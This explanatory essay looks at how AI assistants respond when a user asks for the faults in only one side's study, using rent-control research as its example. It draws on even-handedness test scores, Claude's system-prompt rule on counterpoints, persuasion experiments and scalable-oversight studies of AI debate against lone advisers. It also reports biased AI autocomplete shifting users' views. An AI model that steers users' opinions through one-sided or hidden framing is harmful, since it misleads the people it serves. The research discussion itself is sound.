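| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% | 46% | 3–5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | 28% | 3–5% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% | not given | not given |
| Llama 4 | November 2025 | 66% | 31% | 9% |
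| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 94.9% | not given | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 98.3% | not given | 2.1% |

If each pair is scored only as pass or fail, the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 with Mythos 5 to about 23 with Mythos 5.1. The improvement came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. Both call for one side only, as the supporter's request does. So Mythos 5 had been less even-handed with some one-sided requests, despite its high overall score.

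The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99 percent on the company's test. The site, which is largely automated, also ran its own small test, in which a grader from outside Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs. That is consistent with Anthropic's result, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99 percent from, say, 95.

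The results also depend on the grader. Anthropic repeated part of its 2025 test with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed about some pairs of answers, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether both answers had similar substance and presentation. A test that grades rhetoric and framing can also give much lower scores, as Phan and colleagues' test did.

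The measure of opposing perspectives doesn't suit this request. If the assistant writes the supporter's attack as asked, with no mention of the other side, it gets no credit on that measure, even if it would do the same for an opponent. Anthropic treats a higher score as better, in line with its instruction to Claude to add opposing views. Fable 5.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other recent Claude model in Anthropic's app. Someone who thinks an assistant should simply write the attack would care about even-handedness and refusals, and wouldn't mind a low score for opposing perspectives.

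An assistant can also serve both sides equally well and still produce a more damaging list of objections to one side's study. If the California study has a fatal fault and the San Francisco study doesn't, honest critiques of them should reach different verdicts. A grader that looks only for similar depth and force could mistake this for bias. Researchers could avoid the problem by planting the same statistical error in a study that favours rent control and in one that opposes it. An even-handed assistant would find the error equally often in both and call it equally serious, whichever side the user was on.

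## Adding counterpoints the user did not ask for

An assistant can also write the supporter's attack and then add something in the San Francisco study's defence. Anthropic tells Claude to do this with much of the persuasive writing users request, while OpenAI generally lets its models give only the side a user asks for. In experiments, people tend to judge disputed claims better after hearing two opposed advisers than after hearing one. But a counterpoint helps the supporter only if it addresses the listed faults. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead when the evidence heavily favours one of them.

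### Claude's rule

The clearest rule is in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic puts at the start of every chat in its apps. The version of 1 September 2026, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), covers requests to explain, discuss, defend or argue for a position. Claude should refuse only if the position is very extreme, such as one that endangers children. Otherwise, it should give the best case the position's defenders would make, present it as theirs, and end by "presenting opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even for positions it agrees with".

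If a supporter of rent control asks for an essay defending it, Claude should write the essay and perhaps end with the evidence that landlords respond by cutting supply. Claude might likewise end an essay written for an opponent with the evidence that rent control helps tenants stay in their homes.

The words "even for positions it agrees with" matter because if Claude added counterpoints only when it disagreed, users could work out its opinions from whether one appeared, and one side would get more counterpoints than the other. A counterpoint that always appears is equally likely whether or not the study is sound, so its presence isn't evidence for the study, and the supporter can learn only from its content.

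The rule goes back to at least March 2024. Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, quotes an early version that told Claude to help express widely held views even if it disagreed with them, and then add "a discussion of broader perspectives". The same prompt included a warning against implying, when discussing controversial topics, that there are reasonable perspectives on both sides. By April 2026, the rule had nearly its September wording in the instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, *System Prompts*), and the section on even-handedness in those instructions did not include that warning.

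The prompt of 9 November 2026, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), keeps the rule. It also includes a paragraph about politicians, candidates, parties and their positions, which Anthropic added between late July and the end of October. If a user asks only where a candidate stands, Claude should describe the position without adding arguments from critics or supporters. If a user asks for a critique or a defence, Claude should answer in full, then give the strongest arguments on the other side in a few sentences. Claude should also state settled facts and broad consensus plainly, which restores some of the 2024 warning. Anthropic's November prompt for the older Claude Opus 4.6 has the general rule but not this paragraph.

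These instructions don't apply to everyone who uses Claude. Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The prompts also don't apply to software that other companies build on Claude. And models often leave out the other side, as Anthropic found in its November 2025 test.

### Whether an attack counts

The September rule covers arguing for a position but doesn't mention attacking one. The supporter's request could still fall under it, because "this study is wrong" is an empirical position and listing the study's faults is a way of arguing for it. If so, Claude should end the list with something in the study's defence.

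But the rule has Claude present the text as a case that other people would make. That suits an essay in favour of rent control, whose argument Claude may not believe. It suits a list of a study's faults less well, because Claude should list only the faults it thinks are there. If Claude also ranks them by how much they matter, the supporter already has Claude's honest assessment. On this reading, the supporter has asked for analysis, so the rule doesn't apply.

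In politics, Claude should add counterpoints even to a critique, because the newer paragraph explicitly includes critiques. If the supporter asks for everything wrong with a mayoral candidate's plan to repeal rent control, Claude should criticise the plan and then give the best arguments for it. But the paper by Diamond, McQuade and Qian is economic research, not a party's position, so Claude has clearer instructions to defend a politician's housing plan than to defend the research behind it.

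### Messages that mention the other side

Persuasion researchers have long compared one-sided messages, which give only the arguments for a view, with two-sided messages, which also mention arguments against it. Daniel O'Keefe combined more than 100 studies of this kind, with about 20,000 participants, in a 1999 meta-analysis called *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*. Two-sided messages were neither more nor less persuasive overall. The result depended on how the message handled the opposing arguments.

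Messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of about 0.08. Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of about −0.05. Both effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54 people in 100 and 46.

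Here, the message is the attack on the San Francisco study, so the two kinds of counterpoint could have opposite effects on the supporter. Suppose the assistant writes, "Defenders will say the 1994 vote worked like an experiment, but that fails if the older buildings were already being redeveloped." The supporter's attack is now stronger because it answers the obvious reply. This prepares the supporter well for a debate, but it would probably make someone reading alone more certain that the study is wrong. To give the study a fair hearing, the assistant has to include a sound defence without rebutting it.

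The effect of a two-sided message can also last longer. In an experiment that Lumsdaine and Janis published in 1953, students heard either a one-sided or a two-sided programme arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five years to build many atomic bombs. Both programmes were about equally persuasive at first. A week later, some of the students heard the opposite case. Among them, the effect of the one-sided programme almost vanished, while most of the effect of the two-sided one remained. A supporter who posts a one-sided list on a housing forum may be similarly unprepared when an economist replies.

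These studies measured whether messages changed people's minds, but a persuasive message can be wrong. Testing whether hearing the other side makes people more accurate requires questions with known answers.

### One adviser or two

Researchers looking for ways that people can supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves have compared one-sided with two-sided advice. In "consultancy", a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and a human judge decides whether to believe it. In "debate", two AI advisers argue for opposite answers. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answering questions about a story they hadn't read did better with two advisers than with one.

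Those readers had no reason to prefer either answer, whereas the rent-control supporter does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong prior beliefs. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The researchers took the correct answers from a set of claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

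Each participant first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then spent three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which cited sources and answered their questions, before giving a final answer. When there was only one copy, it argued for a side chosen at random. There were 448 sessions with one copy and 448 with two.

Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent in the debates but went from 61 to 60 percent with a lone adviser. After a debate, people's confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right.

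The averages don't show the comparison that matters most for the supporter, who would in effect have a lone adviser on their own side. The first two rows of the table come from Rahman and colleagues' results for lone advisers. The third can be calculated from their session counts and the share of people who changed their answers.

| What the participant heard | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
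|---|---|---|
| One adviser who agreed with them | 19% (17 of 90) | 10% (14 of 135) |
| One adviser who disagreed with them | 75% (62 of 83) | 51% (71 of 140) |
| Two advisers debating | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |

When a lone adviser supported a participant's mistake, about four in five participants stayed mistaken. With a debate, more than twice as many mistakes were corrected. The debate may also have led slightly more people to abandon a correct answer, 15 percent compared with 10, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

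If we take the percentages at face value, a debate beats an agreeable adviser as long as at least one user in six starts out wrong, which is probably the case in most arguments about policy research. In the second row, a lone adviser who disagreed corrected most mistakes but also led half of the people who had been right into error, so simply contradicting the user is risky.

People with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a lone adviser. For sceptics, the advantage was about 5 points and not statistically significant, partly because they also improved with a lone adviser. The 68 participants each judged many claims, so the results come from fewer people than sessions.

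A counterpoint at the end of a list is also much less than a debate. It may be only a few sentences long, and nobody argues for it further. The closest match is an experiment in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), in which 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time, and it was right on three of the four. Half of them first read two separate AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer, with no rebuttals.

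People who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither group beat the model, which scored 75 percent on its own. The arguments had a clear benefit only on questions the model got wrong. Readers of both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, but there was no clear sign that they held back more when it was wrong than when it was right. They also did slightly worse on a standard measure of how accurate people's stated probabilities are.

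Reading both sides seems to have made people warier of the model in general, which helps only when the model is wrong. This benefit may grow as models become more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues report that, in a study by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with lone advisers when the advisers were stronger, even if they were arguing for the wrong answer, and so became less accurate.

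Short caveats may not change much, since the ones in ChatGPT-3.5's answers didn't stop readers in Leung and Urminsky's studies from ending up with different opinions. Broader answers did shift beliefs in that research, but the supporter asked for a study's faults, and an answer that gave equal space to its strengths would not be what they requested.

### When the user suspects the assistant's politics

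The supporter may also read a defence of the San Francisco study as a sign that the assistant sides with landlords. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much this suspicion matters. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each person had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

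Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing about bias. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a leading politician from that party, and read about Altman's donations and remarks.

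Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a five-point scale. Among those who saw the photograph, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share who gave up the belief altogether was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent among those who saw the photograph. People who had received this warning wrote more and argued back more, as Edwards and Smith's students did with arguments they disliked. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

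Unlike the experiment, a counterpoint doesn't tell people about a bias, but an unrequested one could still give the impression of bias. In the experiments on agreeable chatbots, people considered a chatbot highly biased when it challenged them. If the supporter reacts that way to a defence of the study, they may put their effort into rebutting the defence.

Even so, nearly three quarters of GPT-4.1's influence remained under the strongest warning, so an assistant has reason to include a good counterpoint even if it expects some suspicion. It can reduce that suspicion by using facts the supporter can check in the paper, and by also adding counterpoints when opponents of rent control ask it to attack the California study.

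### Length, rebuke and boilerplate

Counterpoints take up space. A lawyer who asks for the weaknesses of ten studies and gets a defence at the end of each list has to delete all ten before using the lists. In its prompts, Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief and devote most of the answer to the main point, which leaves room for a few sentences of counterpoint at most. The September prompt doesn't cover requests to omit caveats. A debater who has written "I only need the case against" would have good reason to be annoyed by a defence.

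A counterpoint can also sound like a reprimand. "It's important to consider both sides" implies that the user hasn't done so, and the assistant doesn't know whether that is true. The supporter may have read every paper in Kholodilin's review. A factual statement such as "The vote split similar buildings by when they were built" implies nothing about the supporter.

A boilerplate closing sentence such as "Economists continue to debate this issue" fits rent control, tariffs and the minimum wage equally well, and a user who has seen it twenty times will probably skip it. The closest test of such wording is DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning, which told people to treat AI systems as helpful tools and not as definitive sources on contested questions. It had no detectable effect on how far GPT-4.1 persuaded them. Between 76 and 80 percent of participants later recalled correctly what, if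 anything, they had read about bias, so people weren't just overlooking the messages. A vague remark about rent control might do more, since the warning concerned the assistant and not a particular study, but it's hard to see why it would do much more.

### False balance

Boilerplate mostly wastes the user's time. A counterpoint does more harm when it creates false balance by presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. News organisations have had this problem for decades, for example when they pair a climate scientist with someone who denies that people are warming the planet.

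In 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler published experiments on whether people can correct for false balance if they know how expert opinion is divided. All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some also read comments from one expert on each side. The comments should have made little difference, because readers already knew the full count.

Reading the paired comments made people think the experts agreed less overall. Their ratings also differed less between issues on which the experts were nearly unanimous and issues on which they were split. On the nearly unanimous issues, these readers were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

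Koehler's result suggests that if an assistant adds the opposing view to every answer and mentions how few experts hold it, the exchange of arguments may still leave a stronger impression on readers than the number does. It is safer to make the weight of the evidence the main point and to include a minority argument only if it helps the user understand a particular finding.

In 2013, Dixon and Clarke found something similar with vaccines. They randomly assigned 327 people to read different news articles about the supposed link between vaccines and autism. People whose article gave claims for and against a link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

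### The same rule on vaccines and rent control

Suppose a parent asks an assistant to find everything wrong with Hviid and colleagues' 2019 Danish study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The study followed 657,461 children and found that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine. It has real limitations. The researchers did not randomly assign children to receive the vaccine, so families who refused it may have differed in other ways. The researchers also relied on official records for diagnoses, which can miss children with undiagnosed autism.

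The assistant should list these faults, since they are true. But a parent who reads only the list could easily think that the case for the vaccine's safety depends on this one study. Adding "Supporters of vaccination, however, argue that vaccines are safe" would make things worse, because it presents a research finding as one camp's opinion. The parent needs to know what other studies found. In 2014, Taylor, Swerdfeger and Eslick pooled five earlier studies that followed more than 1.2 million children in several countries, and found no link between vaccination and autism. All of these studies would have to share the Danish study's faults, and those faults would have to bias the results in the same direction each time, to overturn the conclusion.

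Suppose another parent asks for everything wrong with the 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that started the scare. The paper described 12 children, and *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010. If Claude applied its rule mechanically, it would end the critique with an opposing perspective, and the only one available is that the vaccine does cause autism. Claude could avoid this by reading "empirical disputes" loosely, or by deciding that the rule doesn't cover critiques, but a rule that needed no loophole would be better. An assistant that adds the state of the evidence, instead of the other side's view, tells both parents the same accurate thing about the research.

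Rent control is harder, because the evidence supports different sides on different questions. Kholodilin's review shows that the evidence on supply is fairly one-sided, and so is the evidence on how often tenants move. But the overall judgement remains open, because a city has to decide how much it values letting current tenants stay compared with having more homes to rent. Economists' consensus against rent control, as DiGiuseppe and Robison describe it, is about the amount and quality of affordable housing, so it doesn't settle how much weight a city should give to a tenant's wish to stay.

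An assistant that treats rent control as a single balanced controversy would therefore wrongly suggest that the evidence on supply is evenly balanced. It would also miss that the supporter could accept the effect on supply and still favour rent control. A counterpoint to the attack on the San Francisco study should be about supply, because the study measured the effect on supply that the supporter wants to disprove.

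### A counterpoint that answers the fault

Suppose the assistant has listed the supporter's four objections and ends with this paragraph:

> Both sides of the rent control debate have reasonable arguments. Critics argue that it discourages landlords from building and maintaining homes, while supporters say it protects vulnerable tenants.

None of this is false, but none of it has anything to do with the San Francisco study. A supporter who has argued about rent control for years has heard it all before, and it wouldn't help them decide whether any of the four objections is a good one. It could have followed an attack on any paper about rent control, however good or bad. A more useful ending would be:

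> Two of these faults are less serious than they look. The study covers one city, but 12 of the 16 studies in a 2024 review also found that rent control reduced supply. The 1994 vote divided similar small buildings by whether they were built before 1980, so differences between the two groups are less likely to explain the result than in an ordinary comparison.

This version is longer than the first, but each sentence after the opening answers a particular objection, and the supporter can check those answers. They might find that the review came from a free-market think tank, which the assistant should mention if it has room, or that some of the 12 studies have the same weaknesses as the San Francisco one. They might argue that buildings from before and after 1980 aren't so similar. Either way, they would be examining the evidence about supply, which the first version gives them no reason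 to do.

The assistant also shouldn't try to answer every criticism. The other supply studies don't answer the objection that Diamond and colleagues inferred the citywide rise in rents instead of measuring it. If the assistant knows of nothing relevant to that fault, it should present the fault without a counterpoint.

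## Pointing out that only one side was examined

Even when the assistant has nothing to say in a study's defence, it can tell the supporter that it has examined only one of the two studies. Saying so takes no position on either study, but it prompts the supporter to hold both to the same standard. In experiments, people often correct for a missing side when they are prompted to think about that side specifically, while general warnings about bias seem to help much less. The remark can also sound like an accusation, and the assistant can tell very little from one request about why the supporter made it.

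### What the supporter learns from a flag

A good counterpoint gives the supporter a reason to think better of the San Francisco study. For example, learning that the 1994 vote divided similar buildings by age should make the study somewhat more credible to them. Saying "I haven't examined the California study" gives them no reason to change their opinion of the San Francisco study.

The conclusion the supporter draws from the list should change. Four faults in the San Francisco study can show how far to trust it, but not whether the California study is any better. They could easily assume that it is, because all the faults listed are in the other side's paper.

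The assistant can flag that it examined only one side without knowing the rest of the research or deciding how evenly the evidence is divided, so the flag carries little risk of false balance. If a parent asks for everything wrong with the Danish vaccine study, "I've examined only this one study" is true and doesn't suggest that experts disagree about vaccines. But it can't replace telling the parent that earlier studies of more than a million children had found the same thing.

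### The cattle thief's standard of proof

The Greek philosopher Heraclitus supposedly taught that nobody can step into the same river twice, because the river is always changing. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, he argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the rancher has no claim to the cow. But he still expects his banker to recognise him and return the money he deposited.

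The argument about identity may be correct, but if everyone applied it, Heraclitus couldn't own anything either. He profits only because he applies it to other people's cows and not to his own savings. Alexander calls this an isolated demand for rigor.

Another of Alexander's examples is closer to rent control. A "Science Czar" reviews a study that finds benefits from the minimum wage and asks for stronger statistical evidence. When the economists provide it, the czar objects that they have shown only a correlation. They then persuade every country in the world to split in half for a ten-year randomised trial, and the czar wonders whether other teams ran the same trial and never published their results. Each objection is reasonable, but the czar then declares the debate over when somebody finds a statistically insignificant trend in the other direction at six restaurants in Ohio.

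The czar's bias became visible only when the czar judged the restaurant study. Nobody could have detected it by checking the objections alone, however carefully. Similarly, all four faults on the supporter's list can be real and fairly described, but a reader still can't tell from the list whether the supporter would tolerate the same faults in the California study.

Alexander accepts strict standards when critics apply them consistently. He doesn't object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about the mathematics behind IQ, because Shalizi is equally demanding about everything else. Alexander recommends asking whether a critic would apply the same argument to other claims. For example, he would have tested a probability argument for the truth of the Gospels by seeing whether it worked equally well for Mormonism, which he calls the control group for Christianity.

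### Applying the same standard to both studies

For rent control, the assistant can compare the two studies by turning each objection to the San Francisco study into a general standard, then checking whether the California study meets it.

| Objection to the San Francisco study | General standard | How the California study does |
|---|---|---|
| The older buildings may have been due for redevelopment anyway | The groups should be alike apart from rent control | Probably worse, because cities choose whether to adopt rent control, and expensive ones may be more likely to |
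| The citywide rise in rents is inferred from the lost supply | The study should measure what it is used to prove | It has a similar problem, because city averages can't show whether the people who stayed put had rent-controlled homes |
| The study covers only small buildings in one city | The sample should be broad | Better, with 373 cities, though all are in one state |
| The address records covered about 44 percent of adults in 1990 | The data should include most of the people concerned | Unknown until someone checks where its figures came from |

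The objection about redevelopment matters most. It applies more strongly to the California study, which had nothing like the 1994 vote to make its groups similar. The supporter could consistently reject both studies over this weakness or tolerate it in both, but they shouldn't reject only the San Francisco study. The comparison doesn't show how strict they should be.

The two studies may not be equally strong. The objection about breadth counts mainly against the San Francisco study, so the supporter can fairly keep using that objection. Both could also be right, because one is about housing supply and the other is about how often people move.

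In the comments on *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, a reader called Plato's Beard points out that an argument isn't flawed just because some people apply it inconsistently. The same-standard test can reveal an unfair comparison, but someone still has to check the trends before 1994 to find out whether the redevelopment objection is right.

A reader called blacktrance adds that people can reasonably argue from a standard they don't hold if their opponent holds it. Suppose a landlords' group dismisses every study of rent control that isn't a randomised trial. The supporter can fairly point out that the San Francisco study wasn't one either, even if they accept correlations as evidence.

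Talking about standards can also be a way to avoid the question. Another reader gives the example of two groups at war, both using brutal tactics. Supporters of one group list the other's crimes, and when someone asks what rules everybody should follow, they complain that this is a distraction. Their complaint is fair if the crimes never get discussed. An assistant can avoid it by listing all of the San Francisco study's faults before mentioning the California study.

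### Asking people to imagine the opposite result

Five years after the death-penalty study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, Lord, Lepper and Preston looked for a way to make people judge welcome and unwelcome research alike. *Considering the opposite* (1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants in all. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty again read conflicting studies. The researchers asked some to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

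Imagining the opposite result reduced the bias more than being asked to be fair did. The same was true in the second experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. This fits Taber and Lodge's results, in which students remained biased despite repeated reminders to be fair. Biased readers usually think they are already being fair, so the reminder gives them nothing new to do.

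The supporter could try this with the San Francisco study alone. Suppose Diamond and colleagues had used the same buildings and records but found that landlords kept just as many homes on the market. Would "it covers only one city" still seem like a serious problem? This test is stricter than a comparison with the California study because the method stays the same, so only the result can explain a change in the supporter's judgement.

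Other research on considering the opposite is encouraging but mixed. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that the technique has reduced overconfidence, confirmation bias and hindsight bias (the feeling of having known the outcome all along). Most of that evidence comes from laboratory studies of students, though the technique has also had some good results with managers and police officers.

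The technique can also help with problems that have a definite answer. In Wason's rule-discovery task, people try to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers and tend to propose only sets that fit their first guess. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* reports that people trained to think in opposites were significantly more likely to solve it.

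However, the gains can be small. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested considering the opposite on people whose ratings of a supplier were influenced by a high score they had seen earlier. The technique lowered some of their ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and left others unchanged.

### Warnings that did and didn't work

In a March 2026 *Science Advances* study of biased AI autocomplete, warnings did not protect people from the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote with the help of an AI set up to favour one side. If a participant typed "In my view", the AI might complete the sentence with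 an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

On a five-point scale, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who did not. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward it. About three quarters of the people who had AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

The researchers also tried a disclaimer similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes", but people remained just as easy to influence. Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, and that "nothing helped".

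This is evidence against general disclaimers, but it may apply less to flags. The writers learned that the AI was biased but not which arguments it had left out, so they had no obvious way to correct for the bias. The supporter would learn from the flag exactly which study the assistant hadn't examined, and could then check it.

Warnings were more successful in two experiments on web searches, reported in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited people with firm opinions on milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms and showed each person 12 search results, six on each side. In some conditions, they labeled four results that agreed with the participant with a warning about confirmation bias and a suggestion to choose something else. In some conditions, they also hid those results until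 the participant clicked a button saying they knew about the risk.

| What participants saw | First experiment (282 people) | Second experiment (307 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 58% | 53% |
| Warning labels on agreeable results | not tested | 41% |
| Warning labels, with those results hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Warning labels on random results, with those results hidden | 55% | 56% |

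The percentages are the average share of each person's clicks that went to results they agreed with. A label on its own seems to have had some effect, though Rieger and colleagues don't report a separate significance test for the drop from 53 to 41 percent. People clicked on fewer than three results on average, so the drop amounts to roughly one person in three opening one fewer page they agreed with.

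It's also unclear whether this made anyone less biased. Half the results agreed with each participant, so 53 percent was already close to an even split. With the label, people read more of the other side than of their own. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the right share is. They found no evidence that the labels affected people's opinions or made them better at judging how one-sided their own clicks were.

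Hiding the results may have worked partly because people wanted to save themselves a click, rather than because they were thinking about confirmation bias. People avoided hidden results even when the researchers had chosen them at random, and 56 percent of participants in the hidden conditions never opened one. Rieger and colleagues conclude that designers should rely on labels and leave the results visible, because hiding them can manipulate people. An assistant could manipulate the supporter in the same way by withholding their list until they agreed to examine the California study.

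Rieger and colleagues had to know each participant's opinion to decide which results to label. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) tested labels that only state whether a page is for, against or neutral on an issue. People who saw these labels clicked on pages with a wider range of views, but again their opinions did not systematically change. An asymmetry flag is more like these labels, since the assistant can write it without knowing what the user believes.

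### A notice to read or a question to answer

Considering the opposite requires people to think, whereas they can read a warning and carry on as before. Two other methods that worked also required an answer. Brenner and colleagues had students rate the arguments they hadn't seen, and Leung and Urminsky had people consider what they would have thought if they had done the opposite search.

But people don't always need to answer a question. Enke's hint was only a reminder to pay attention to the hidden numbers, and it greatly reduced the error. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* tested ways to help people who keep believing misinformation after a retraction. It compared having people write at least three arguments for the opposite view with giving them three, and also tested training people to be aware of the bias. The paper reports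 success with both the supplied arguments and the training, though the researchers also asked the people given arguments to spend time on them and think of more.

Whether the user answers may therefore matter less than whether the message makes them think about something specific. "I haven't checked whether the California study has the same problem" gives them something specific to consider, unlike "AI can make mistakes." This is an inference from several kinds of experiment, because direct tests of asymmetry flags are hard to find.

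The assistant could make the supporter think harder by asking, "Which of these four objections would also count against the California study?" The supporter might enjoy the exercise or find it patronising, and a lawyer with a filing deadline would be annoyed. The assistant could instead offer, "Shall I check the California study for the same problems?" A user can accept with one word or easily ignore the offer, but the people who most need the comparison may be the most likely to ignore it.

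The supporter can also write down which faults would make them reject a study, before knowing how that list will affect their side, and then ask the assistant to check both papers against it. They would find it harder to excuse a fault in the California study if they had already called it fatal. Naaman similarly writes down his own thoughts before using AI, so that the original idea is his.

### Why one request says little about motive

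Someone who intends to examine both studies has to start with one of them, so their first request looks the same as the supporter's. The assistant sees only the user's messages, so it may be wrong even about the supporter. They may already have spent a weekend on the California study, or they may know from experience that large samples impress them too easily and want help resisting this paper.

Anthropic tells Claude not to make claims about anyone's mental state or motivation, including the user's, and not to speculate about motives unless specifically asked. One reason it gives is that Claude depends on what the user says and can't verify it. The instruction is in the September 2026 prompt's section on users' wellbeing, so Anthropic was probably thinking mainly of mental health, but the wording also applies to an argument about rent control. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not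 to make negative assumptions about people's judgement or abilities.

These instructions allow Claude to say "I've examined only the San Francisco study" because that is a statement about its own work, while "You seem to want this study to be wrong" is speculation about the user. If the supporter asks, "Am I being unfair to this study?", Claude can discuss their reasoning because they have invited it to.

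Even an accurate accusation would probably fail. A supporter who feels accused may never look at the California study and may instead argue back, as people did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

### When people learn to accuse others of bias

Yudkowsky raises a different problem in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He once told his mother that when experts say they are 99 percent confident, they are right only about 70 percent of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this scepticism to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She replied, "Are you kidding? This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

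Yudkowsky also describes telling someone about disconfirmation bias and how clever people can argue themselves into mistakes. The next time Yudkowsky said something this person disliked, they accused him of being a sophisticated arguer without identifying any flaw in what he had said. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument" because people can use it to dismiss anything.

These are anecdotes, though Yudkowsky also cites Taber and Lodge's finding that knowledgeable people were often more biased. Before he mentions overconfidence, he now explains disconfirmation bias, hoping people will watch for it in themselves.

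An assistant that taught the supporter the phrase "isolated demand for rigor" could make their arguments worse. When an economist objected to the California study, the supporter could ask why the economist hadn't raised the same objection to every other study, instead of answering it. The economist could reply in the same way, and they would both stop discussing housing.

The assistant can reduce this risk by saying what it hasn't checked, without naming the bias. "I haven't checked the California study for this fault" is hard to use as an insult, because it refers to one fault in one paper and the supporter can check whether the study has it.

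### Describing the answer, not the person

Suppose the assistant lists the four faults and ends with this:

> You've only asked me to criticise the study you disagree with, which may be a sign of confirmation bias. I'd encourage you to be just as critical of evidence that supports your own views.

The assistant has guessed what the supporter believes and why they asked. It has also given them advice that applies to every subject, when the real question is about two housing studies. A better flag is shorter and more specific:

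> I've examined only the San Francisco study, so this list doesn't show which study is stronger. Shall I check the California study for the same four problems?

All of this is true whether the user is a partisan, a student or a referee. The user can see what the list doesn't establish, and can get the missing comparison by typing "yes". The assistant must then examine the California study as thoroughly as it did the San Francisco one, or the offer is misleading.

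The assistant should put the flag at the end, after the complete list, because at the start it could look like a condition or a lecture the user has to get through first. It should include the flag only when there is a real other side. A referee who uploads one manuscript has no opposing paper for the assistant to check, and an invented "other side" would only waste the referee's time.

### The first request and the fifth

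Suppose the supporter pastes in four more studies that find harm from rent control and asks for the faults in each. If the assistant adds the same flag every time, the supporter will soon stop reading it. Anthropic also tells Claude not to be heavy-handed or repetitive with its views. The same restraint makes sense for flags, even though a flag isn't exactly a view. After the first flag, the assistant can write the next three lists without one.

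By the fifth request to attack the same side's claims, the assistant can point out a pattern. The pattern probably isn't an accident, because a user who picked a side at random each time would choose the same side all five times in only one of 16 conversations. But it doesn't show the supporter's motive, since a tenants' lawyer answering five studies in a landlords' brief would make the same requests.

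The five damaging lists may also have made the whole body of research look worthless to the supporter, even if the assistant could have produced them for good studies. The illustrative critic, for example, writes a convincing attack on 80 percent of true claims. If all five studies are right, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, it will still write five convincing attacks about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

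The assistant could therefore add one more flag:

> I've now looked for faults in five studies that find harm from rent control, and in none that find benefits. Most studies have some faults, so these lists don't show which side has better evidence. If you want to compare the two sides, I can start with the California study.

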